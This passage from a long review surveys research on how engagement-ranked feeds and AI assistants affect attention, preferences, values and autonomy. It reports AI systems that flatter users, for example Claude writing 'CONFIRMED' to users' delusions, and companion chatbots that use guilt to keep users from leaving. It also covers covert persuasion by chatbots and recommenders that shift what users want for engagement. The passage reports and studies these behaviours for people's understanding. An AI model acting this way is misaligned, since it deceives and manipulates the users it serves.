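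Defenders of the argument also say that people learn whom to notice, and how, by doing it and seeing how others react. If software picks out whom to notice, people get less practice, much as drivers of highly automated cars tend to stop watching the road. A good objection is that nobody can sort through the whole internet unaided, and a feed that found the friend's posts among thousands of others would help its user be a better friend. Defenders accept that a different kind of feed could do this, and that their evidence for lasting damage to moral attention is indirect and mostly correlational.

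### Regretted time

The best evidence on regret comes from experiments that let people limit their screen time. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran a randomised experiment in which some phone users could set such limits in advance. These people cut their use substantially, which suggests that they already wanted to use their phones less. Using an economic model fitted to the results, the economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That estimate includes use prompted by friends' messages or boredom, so it does not isolate the effect of ranking.

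Milli and colleagues tested ranking more directly. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the engagement-based feed would have shown each of them. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Each participant then saw the tweets collected for them in random order and said whether they wanted to see others like each one.

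Overall, participants slightly preferred the tweets from the engagement-based feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much answers typically vary, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small.) So the ranking did not generally fill feeds with things people disliked. For political tweets, however, participants preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's internal experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. The tiny overall preference suggests that this extra time is a poor guide to extra satisfaction. But the survey asked about single tweets, so it could not detect whether people enjoyed every tweet and still regretted the time they spent on the feed.

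### Concentration

*Feeds, Feelings, and Focus* (Nguyen et al., 2025) combined 71 studies of short videos, with a total of 98,299 participants. People who used short videos more tended to do worse on measures of attention (a correlation of −0.38) and of inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse (−0.41). Correlations of this size are substantial in psychology, but they don't show that short videos cause the difference, because people who already find it hard to concentrate may prefer short videos.

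Experiments can settle the direction of causation, but the available ones are small or test something broader than ranking. In *Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions*, Chiossi and colleagues (2023) interrupted 60 people during a task that required them to remember to do something later. During the break, each person used TikTok, used Twitter, watched YouTube or rested. Only the TikTok group became clearly worse at remembering. The effect appeared straight after the break, so it is evidence of distraction rather than of a lasting loss.

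*Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being* (Castelo et al., 2025) describes a larger trial in which 467 people blocked the internet on their phones, some for the first two weeks of the study and others for the next two. Calls and text messages still worked. Participants' performance on a test of sustained attention improved by about as much as people typically lose over ten years of ageing. If the result holds up, the effect of phones on concentration is at least partly reversible, which is good news for adults like the viewer in case 1. But the block removed maps, email and news as well as feeds, and the participants had all volunteered for a study about using their phones less.

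None of these studies compared an engagement-ranked feed with another ranking of the same videos, so the format may cause most of the distraction. An endless supply of thirty-second clips in random order might be just as distracting, in which case changing w would not help.

### What feeds make prominent

There is better evidence that engagement ranking changes what people see. In their Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues also asked what emotions each tweet expressed. Tweets selected by engagement expressed more anger than those selected chronologically, by 0.47 standard deviations, or 0.75 for political tweets alone. The engagement-based tweets also expressed more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. After reading them, people felt somewhat worse about the other side, by 0.17, and somewhat angrier. They also felt slightly happier, sadder and more anxious. Of these three changes,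 the researchers had predicted only the increase in happiness.

Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a similar pattern for values in general. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and scored the posts in each user's feeds against the answers. Posts at odds with a person's values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts in line with them. Epstein and colleagues attribute this to people engaging with posts that provoke them, which the ranking counts as interest. The mismatch is harmful if the feed picks the most infuriating examples of opposing views and readers take them as typical, but people may also have good reason to read those they disagree with.

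In the largest experiments on whether feed ranking changes people's opinions, Guess and colleagues assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users to either a chronological feed or the usual one for three months around the 2020 US election. Each platform had more than 20,000 participants, including the comparison group. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Their political attitudes and their feelings about the other party did not measurably change. This is strong evidence that switching off an engagement-based feed does not quickly make people less polarised.

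All those users had already spent years with the ranked feed. Some X users had chosen the chronological feed, so Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could test switching in both directions in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. Moving people from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had little effect, as on Facebook.

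The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, attributes the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The algorithm introduced users to conservative activists, and users kept following these accounts after it was turned off. The experiment found no effect on which party people said they supported.

The Facebook null result therefore can't show that ranked feeds are harmless, because some of their effects may remain after the ranking stops. The X result, in turn, doesn't show that engagement ranking in general pushes people to the right. According to Nature Asia's summary of the paper, *Social sciences* (2026), the feed showed more conservative and activist posts and demoted traditional news outlets, which could reflect the users and settings of one platform in one year. A changed view about inflation also isn't a harm in itself. How feeds might change what people want, and when that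 would be wrong, are questions about values as well as attention.

### Experiments that change the ranking

Ranked and chronological feeds differ in many ways. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) tests the effect of one difference, how prominently hostile political posts appear. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes. For ten days, without X's cooperation, the extension moved these posts down for some people and up for others. On a scale from 0 to 100, people's feelings towards the other party shifted by a little more than 2 points, becoming warmer when the posts were moved down and colder when they were moved up. The effect was about the same for Democrats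 and Republicans. The shift was small, but the experiment was short and changed only the order of posts.

Another approach lets users choose the weights. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that scores posts by the values they express and lets people set how much of each value they want. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, people used these controls to build feeds that matched their values and differed substantially from the engagement-driven ones. It is not yet known whether people would keep using such a feed or be better off after a year with it.

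Ranking tweets by what people say they want can also make a feed more one-sided. Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated and kept the ten that the person valued most. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one, but almost all the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided much of this problem. The test used only about twenty tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement, so it is weak evidence of what a platform could do with millions.

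Even the best of these experiments change the feeds of only a few thousand people while everyone else's stay the same. If angry posts reach more people, writers learn to write angrily, and their posts appear in chronological feeds too. An experiment comparing ranked and chronological feeds would miss this effect because both groups read the same angrier writers. Ranking also influences whom people choose to follow, so even a chronological feed reflects its effects. Both problems would make the measured effects too small. Measuring mood straight after reading could make them too large, since the change may be gone by morning. A ten-day or three-month trial also provides little evidence about how ranked feeds affect a child who has used them since the age of nine.

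### Chatbots tuned for conversation length

A developer can make a chatbot favor replies that keep people talking by ranking candidate replies the way a video feed ranks videos. Irvine and colleagues (2023), at the companion-chatbot company Chai Research, describe doing this in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They trained a second model to predict which replies would keep a user in the conversation, then had the chatbot generate several candidates and send the one rated most likely to do so. In tests on real users, average conversations became up to 70% longer.

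In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. The chatbots answered 37% of them with an emotional tactic, such as a guilt-inducing remark or a hint of something the user would miss. In controlled experiments, such replies produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye as neutral ones. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The audit can't establish that the companies trained for this effect, because a chatbot could have learned clinging farewells from romantic fiction. Either way, a developer that measures success by conversation length would have little reason to remove these replies.

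## Values: systems that change what people want

A feed ranked by engagement earns more when people respond strongly to what it offers. The software can get stronger responses by learning what people like, but also by changing what they like. A preference shift is a change in what a person wants caused by using a system.

Researchers know much more about how AI influences people's opinions than about how it influences their preferences or values. An opinion is a view about what is true or what should happen, such as that the death penalty should be legal. A preference is a ranking of options, such as wanting news more than gossip. A value is a standard, such as honesty or loyalty, that a person uses to judge options and sometimes her own preferences. Someone can come to prefer gossip while still believing that a good citizen follows the news.

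### Russell's claim about feeds

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a well-known version of the argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He wrote that for an algorithm that maximises clicks, "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they already like to click on. The feed can then offer items that the user is likely to click on, which brings in more money. Russell added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

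In that passage he argues from incentives and gives no measurements. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), the blogger zachfreitasgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way but doubted that existing ones did, because changing people is hard and an algorithm probably gains more by showing them things they already want. A feed can also raise clicks by introducing someone to a new channel, which gives her information without changing her tastes.

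Russell later co-authored *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which is more cautious. It notes that recommender systems had traditionally been designed to satisfy users' current wants, although YouTube, Meta and others had begun to train some for long-term engagement. It adds that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

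A weaker claim does not depend on long-term training. Franklin (2022) argued in a talk that feeds recommend a narrow selection of content, which makes users more alike and more predictable. The company running the feed benefits from this even if nobody planned it.

### Ten rounds of news and outrage

Suppose a feed shows a user either news or outrage clips in each of ten rounds, and she rates what she sees. At first she gives news 6 and clips 4. If the feed shows her clips three times, her tastes change, and from then on she gives clips 9 and news 3. The two simplest plans produce these totals:

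news every round: 10 × 6 = 60

clips every round: 3 × 4 + 7 × 9 = 75

A system that maximises her total rating over the ten rounds will choose clips. Compared with news, clips lose 2 points in each of the first three rounds and gain 3 in each of the other seven. The system doesn't need a concept of manipulation, only enough data to learn that people who see clips early give higher ratings later. Over five rounds the two plans tie at 30, so changing her preferences raises the total only if the game lasts at least six rounds. A system that maximises only the next rating will always show her news.

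It is tempting to conclude that she is better off with clips, since she gave the higher ratings herself. But the total of 75 uses her first tastes for three rounds and her later tastes for seven, and the feed produced the later ones. If one set of tastes judges all ten rounds, the results are:

| Plan | Judged by her first tastes | Judged by her later tastes |
|---|---|---|
| News every round | 60 | 30 |
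| Clips every round | 40 | 90 |

Averaging the columns gives a ranking that depends on how the ratings are weighted and scaled. With equal weights, clips win by 65 to 45, but news wins if her first tastes get more than three-quarters of the weight. Clips also do well in the average because her later ratings are more extreme: her first tastes favour news by 20 points, and her later tastes favour clips by 60. If an analyst rescales the ratings to make those leads equal, equal weights produce a tie. The ratings don't determine the right weights or scale, so an analyst who ranks the two plans has to side with either her earlier or her later tastes. Declining to rank them doesn't help, because the feed still has to show her something.

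### Penalising shifts in simulated users

Carroll and colleagues proposed that companies predict such shifts before they release a new recommender. They tested the idea on simulated users, whose true tastes they could look up. They trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each to infer how tastes change. They gave it only the items on offer and the item the user picked, which a real company would also log. The model could then estimate how the same users' tastes would change under a different recommender.

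To decide which changes in users' tastes were suspicious, the researchers compared them with no change at all and with what they called natural preference shifts, the way tastes would change if the feed picked items at random. They then trained a recommender that earned reward for engagement and for choosing items that would have suited the user's initial tastes and those she would have developed with a random feed.

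Without this addition, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for a short-sighted one. But when the researchers judged the recommenders' choices by users' initial tastes, the long-term one scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one scored 1.99. With the addition, the long-term recommender scored 6.21 by initial tastes, and its engagement score fell to 5.28, a loss of about 30% that the researchers describe as slight.

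We can't tell from these results whether real feeds behave like this, because the researchers made the simulated users more predictable when they held certain tastes and deliberately chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would exploit that. To test Russell's claim directly, researchers would give some real users a recommender trained for long-term engagement and others one trained only for immediate engagement. Months later, they would ask both groups what they want to watch when neither feed is choosing for them.

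### Eight definitions of alignment

Two years later, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked what a system should aim for if it can change the person it serves. Engineers usually model an AI system as an agent that takes actions, moves between states of the world and collects rewards from a fixed function R. The paper replaces R with R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including her tastes, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ. The paper calls a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no way of acting is best according to every θ the person could reach, which is true of the ten rounds.

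The paper compares eight definitions of an aligned system. The table below applies them to the ten rounds, assuming the user's tastes would have stayed the same without the feed.

| Definition | Whose tastes count | Choice over ten rounds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | Clips, 75 to 60 | Pays the system to make her easier to please |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Clips, 90 to 60 | Ignores what she wanted before |
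| Initial reward | Hers at the start | News, 60 to 40 | Can hold her to tastes she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | News, 60 to 40 | Gives up on helping her change for the better |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but the system must not alter how they develop | News | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, looking one step ahead | News, 6 to 4 each round | Overlooks later costs |
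| Privileged reward | Those the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Somebody has to decide which tastes are correct |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Depends on the value of having no feed | Often permits only inaction |

Under real-time reward, a system has more incentive to change people the further ahead it plans. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which a person can change once and cannot change back. If the changed person would yield a higher average reward, a system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to change them. Final reward allows even more influence, since the system only has to win the person over by the end. Carroll and colleagues liken it to the usual training of chatbots on people's ratings, in which flattery can earn a good rating.

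Initial reward, which judges a system by a person's original wishes, can go wrong, although it looks safer because the system gains nothing by changing those wishes. The paper illustrates this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry, and he comes to hate it. The assistant keeps pushing because it is still doing well by his original wishes.

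Systems with short planning horizons have a different problem, which is that they can't account for later effects. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but leaves people disillusioned with the feed later. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Shortening the horizon can therefore remove one kind of influence while encouraging another.

The last definition, ParetoUD, requires a plan to be at least as good as having no system, according to every set of tastes the person could reach. Among the plans that pass, it picks one that cannot be improved for one set of tastes without making it worse for another. If going without the feed is worth 5 points a round to the user, by both her first and later tastes, then a feed of only news fails by her later tastes and a feed of only clips fails by her first. A mix of four clips and six news items passes, with 52 points by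 her first tastes and 54 by her later ones. But if going without the feed is worth 6 points a round, no mix passes and the feed has to stay off.

All eight definitions either allow influence that people would object to or are too cautious to be useful. The paper reaches this conclusion even when assuming that the designer knows exactly how tastes change and cares only about the user. It suggests that acceptable assistants may still be possible, since people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

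### When is a change acceptable?

The totals alone don't show whether a change in what someone wants is good or bad. If the clips were violin lessons, dull for three weeks and a joy afterwards, the totals would be the same, but most people would approve of the change. People have proposed several standards for telling good changes from bad ones.

Under one standard, a change in what people want is acceptable if it would have happened anyway. This is the idea behind natural preference shifts. It rules out the outrage feed, but it also rules out most teaching, because a teacher tries to change pupils in ways that would not have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main reason to have an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. Friends also change people in ways few would call harmful. A woman who goes hiking to keep a friend company, for example,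 may end up caring about wild places for the rest of her life. Natural changes can also be bad, since a lonely man can grow bitter even if no feed influences him.

Consent handles some of these cases better. Someone who starts therapy or downloads an app to quit smoking has agreed to let it change her. However, a person can consent to incompatible things. In another of the paper's examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order her fast food. Consent given after the change is weak evidence, because the user in the ten rounds would approve of clips by round ten. Consent given beforehand may be poorly informed, since it's hard to know what caring about something is like before one does. Friends also change what people want, usually without asking permission.

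A third standard relies on meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. A smoker, for example, may want to stop wanting cigarettes. By this standard, the feed wronged the user if she began the ten rounds wanting not to become someone who enjoys outrage. A student who wants to learn to love difficult books has no such complaint about her teacher. The paper's model cannot represent these wishes directly, and the paper suggests extending it so that a person can rate the move from one set of tastes to another. But influence can change meta-preferences too. A man who grew up in a strict sect may want never to doubt it, and by this standard a friend who gives him good reasons to doubt wrongs him. People also have no meta-preferences on many matters.

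The clearest abuse is secretly steering people towards tastes they have said they don't want, which is wrong by the standards of both consent and meta-preferences. A company could check for this by asking users in advance which things they would like to want more or less. The two standards lead to different conclusions mainly about children, converts and people who have changed their minds, and philosophers disagreed about these cases long before recommender systems existed.

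### Persuasion by chatbots

Experiments with real people have mostly measured opinions. This includes the experiment on X's feed, which changed the political issues that people prioritised. Chatbots can change opinions in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped to choose the topics and could earn cash bonuses. The debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points more than a chat about something neutral did, and the AI moved them by a further 4.6 points.

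The AI's advantage apparently came from the volume of its writing, about 294 words per reply compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views moved, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. Accuracy matters for the standards above because someone persuaded by true claims has much less to complain about than someone persuaded by false ones. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) also found, across 19 models and 76,977 participants, that the training and prompting methods that made AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate.

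When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised about 15 pence more per person than professional canvassers did. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation, and there was no sign that people the AI had spoken to cared more about the cause.

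These participants had agreed to a conversation with someone who wanted to change their minds. The worry about assistants is that a company could steer people quietly during ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in another group that had a single openly persuasive conversation. In a ballot on the proposal, the estimated shifts would have been 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

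The hidden campaign failed partly because its subject seldom came up. Four in ten users in that group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. The arguments also had little effect on the users they did reach, an estimated 0.068. Users rated this chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it. This is good evidence against the fear that a few hidden instructions can easily sway an electorate, although Velez and colleagues note that even a small effect could matter in a close election. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because a person may resist an argument about taxes and still come to like whatever she sees every evening.

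### Writing with AI

An assistant that finishes people's sentences can influence their views without arguing. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about contested issues, some with autocomplete suggestions that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, those who had used the biased assistant expressed attitudes closer to its position. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants mostly didn't notice the bias or the change in their views, and Scientific American reports that warning them before or after the writing task didn't help.

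*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that this happens because people who write with AI suggestions spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the ones on the screen. People also defer to AI in tasks with no political content. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time.

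AI can also change a text without changing its author's mind. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Heavy use of an AI assistant was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took neither side. But participants chose how heavily to use it, and those without a firm view may have let it do more of the writing.

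A second test avoids this problem. The researchers took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and had three language models revise them using the expert feedback the students had received. The students made small changes that went in various directions, while the models made large changes that moved the essays in a common direction. The models did this even when told only to correct grammar. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for these cars, since the perks did not outweigh the cons. After a grammar edit, the sentence said instead that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

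### Do people become more alike?

If millions of people take suggestions from a few models, their writing may converge. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, reviews several controlled experiments on this. In one, by Doshi and Hauser, access to AI ideas made individual stories better, which gave each writer a good reason to use the ideas, but it also made the stories more similar to one another.

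Speech has changed too. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) analysed more than a million hours of recordings and found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common in spontaneous speech after the chatbot's release in November 2022. People may adopt these words without changing their opinions. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) warn that models could standardise reasoning as well as language, but word counts are not enough to support that much larger claim.

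Academic reviewing shows something closer to a change in values, since reviewers need standards for what makes research good. Abdulhai and colleagues studied reviews for a leading machine learning conference in 2026. AI had written or heavily edited about a fifth of them. The AI-generated reviews gave less weight to the clarity and significance of the research, and scored papers a point higher on average. The reviewers who submitted them may not have adopted these standards, but the reviews could still affect which papers the conference accepted.

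Personalised assistants might prevent some of this convergence. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a mathematical model of writers who repeatedly adapt to an assistant that may also adapt to them. In the model, a shared assistant can pull everyone towards one norm, while personalised assistants can preserve differences between writers.

### The lock-in hypothesis

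Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that convergence could reinforce itself. Models learn from what people write, people learn from the models, and new models learn from those people. A user then hears her own earlier opinion from the AI, mistakes it for independent support, and becomes more confident. The next model learns from her greater confidence. Over time the group may settle on a false belief that new evidence can hardly shift.

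Their formal model has one AI and N − 1 users, all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. The AI gives each user's belief a weight λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group locks in to a wrong answer if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the product of the three numbers is 0.25, and the group finds the truth. With both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, and the group becomes confident in something false. People tend to give each voice less weight as the number of voices grows, so the condition for lock-in may be harder to meet in a large population than it looks. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users, both of which would work against lock-in. Personalising the AI would not necessarily help, because one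 person and one assistant can form their own echo chamber.

The researchers also simulated 100 people with a language model and had them repeatedly consult an AI authority that had information about the group's views. On all four topics, the group converged near one extreme. This result depends heavily on the instructions that told the simulated people how far to trust the authority.

Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that real users had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in what people typed. This variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. It also began to fall faster, or rise more slowly, at each of three dates when a new version of a model arrived, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six of their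 measures pointed towards lower variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence and don't know why the drops occurred. The data also record only what people brought up with a chatbot, and a person who asks it fewer moral questions may have the same morals as before.

The hypothesis is harder to extend from beliefs to values because the formal model assumes a true answer that the group can miss, and it is debatable whether moral questions have one. If they don't, convergence is not an error in the model's sense, but it could still be dangerous. The researchers give the example of a society that settles on accepting slavery. To reconsider, it would need people who disagree, and lock-in would leave it with few or none.

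## Autonomy: handing judgement and skills to AI assistants

A person can keep her values and still stop acting on them if an assistant decides for her. Assistants may weaken autonomy through deference, deskilling or emotional dependence. Deference means accepting the assistant's judgement instead of one's own, as when someone asks whether her partner is manipulative and acts on the answer. Deskilling means losing a skill by not using it, which could happen to a doctor who spends years letting software find the growths in scans. Emotional dependence means needing the assistant for comfort or company, so that going without it is distressing.

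Deference, deskilling and dependence can occur separately. A driver who relies on satnav may forget the way across town but still decide for herself where to go. The man in case 2 may write as well as ever and still send whatever the assistant drafts, and someone who talks to a chatbot every night because he is lonely may ignore all its advice. Researchers look for deference in transcripts, test for deskilling by taking the AI away, and look for dependence in surveys and trials of well-being.

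### Why training on approval can reward flattery

Deferring to an assistant is riskier when it is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters its user at the expense of accuracy. The user then defers mostly to her own first guess, which the assistant has restated with more confidence.

Sycophancy can come from the way developers train assistants. They first train a language model on a large body of text, then refine it with human feedback. People compare replies and pick the one they prefer, and the developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those choices. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its replies score well with the preference model.

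Suppose a user shows an assistant a weak business plan. The people rating the replies give an honest critique 7 points for usefulness and a flattering reply 5, but they also add 3 points, without noticing, to any reply that agrees with the user. The flattering reply therefore scores 8 and the critique 7. Training then makes the assistant more likely to flatter users, although nobody at the company wanted it to.

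OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version praised bad ideas and endorsed users' doubts and anger, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some testers had felt that something was wrong with the model's behaviour, but users in trials seemed to like it, and the company released it.

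### Deference in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues ran the largest study of deference, looking for what they call situational disempowerment. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. The word "situational" distinguishes this from a general lack of wealth or freedom, because a millionaire who is deceived is disempowered in this sense, while a prisoner who sees his situation clearly and acts on his values may not be.

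Their example is a woman deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is scrubland. It might describe the forest accurately but pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature, contrary to her own values. Or she might ask it to draft her comment to the council because she is short of time, and the draft might not express her view.

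The conversations with Claude date from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. For distorted beliefs, letting a wrong statistic pass counts as mild and confirming a delusion counts as severe. These ratings measure only the potential for harm. When the rating was moderate or severe, the larger model also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user writing that she regretted a message.

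| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 | 0.048%, or 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018%, or 1 in 5,600 |

The signs of harm came from both severe cases and moderate ones, which were much more common, so dividing 0.048 by 0.076 does not give the share of severe cases that ended in harm. About 1 conversation in 245 had moderate potential to distort beliefs. Of the moderate and severe cases together, roughly one in ten showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief. The true share may be higher, since people who regret following an assistant's advice seldom return to the conversation to say so.

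The rates varied by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% on health and under 1% on software. The 8% is not comparable with the 0.076%, which covers only severe potential related to beliefs.

Most of the distorted beliefs started with the user. Typically, a user brought a suspicion and asked whether she was crazy, Claude emphatically agreed with the suspicion, and she returned with a larger one. In the worst cases, Claude wrote "CONFIRMED" in reply to claims that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking the user. Some users then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. In its summary of the study, Anthropic stresses that users were not "being passively manipulated" but asked for verdicts and scripts and rarely objected to them. It concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary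 but not enough.

Users' ratings were a poor guide to these harms. Overall, users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm above average. Ratings fell below average when users had acted on the assistant's words and showed regret, but users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly. Approval is therefore least reliable as a training signal when the assistant has successfully misled the user.

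Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would make this worse. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used a standard preference model to select among the answers. The selected answers were about as disempowering as the answers overall. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, but using it did not reduce the problem. Raw thumbs-up ratings might have favoured disempowering replies more strongly.

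The percentages are best treated as rough. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings came within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale, "moderate" is within one level of "severe". Small error rates also matter when cases are rare. The 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 3,000 as severe, it would add about 500 false cases, nearly half of the total.

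A single transcript also can't show whether the user asked friends the same question, came back every day for a year, or would have acted differently without the assistant. Friends flatter people too, and advice columns have long told readers to leave their partners, but the study has no comparable rates for friends or advice columns. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. That could be because Claude changed, users became more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different people were leaving ratings.

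Anthropic was also studying its own product and used its own models as judges. The company had an interest in low numbers, although it published some embarrassing findings. Two of the four researchers worked there. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written the paper on gradual disempowerment, so the team's prior commitments did not all favour low numbers. Outsiders can apply the published prompts to other assistants, but they can't check the transcripts.

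### Do skilled people lose their skills?

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues published the study in 2025, and *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews it. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen, and doctors then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it.

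If that drop reflects lost skill, the loss was large and fast. But patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after, and the two groups differed. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, so that difference should have raised detection. However, the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The average number of adenomas per patient fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a change that could be chance, and the number of advanced adenomas did not fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls this hard to reconcile with skill loss. It may only mean that doctors still notice the most obvious growths, or that advanced ones are too rare for a study of this size to detect a change.

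A larger Norwegian trial found no deskilling. The trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
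|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

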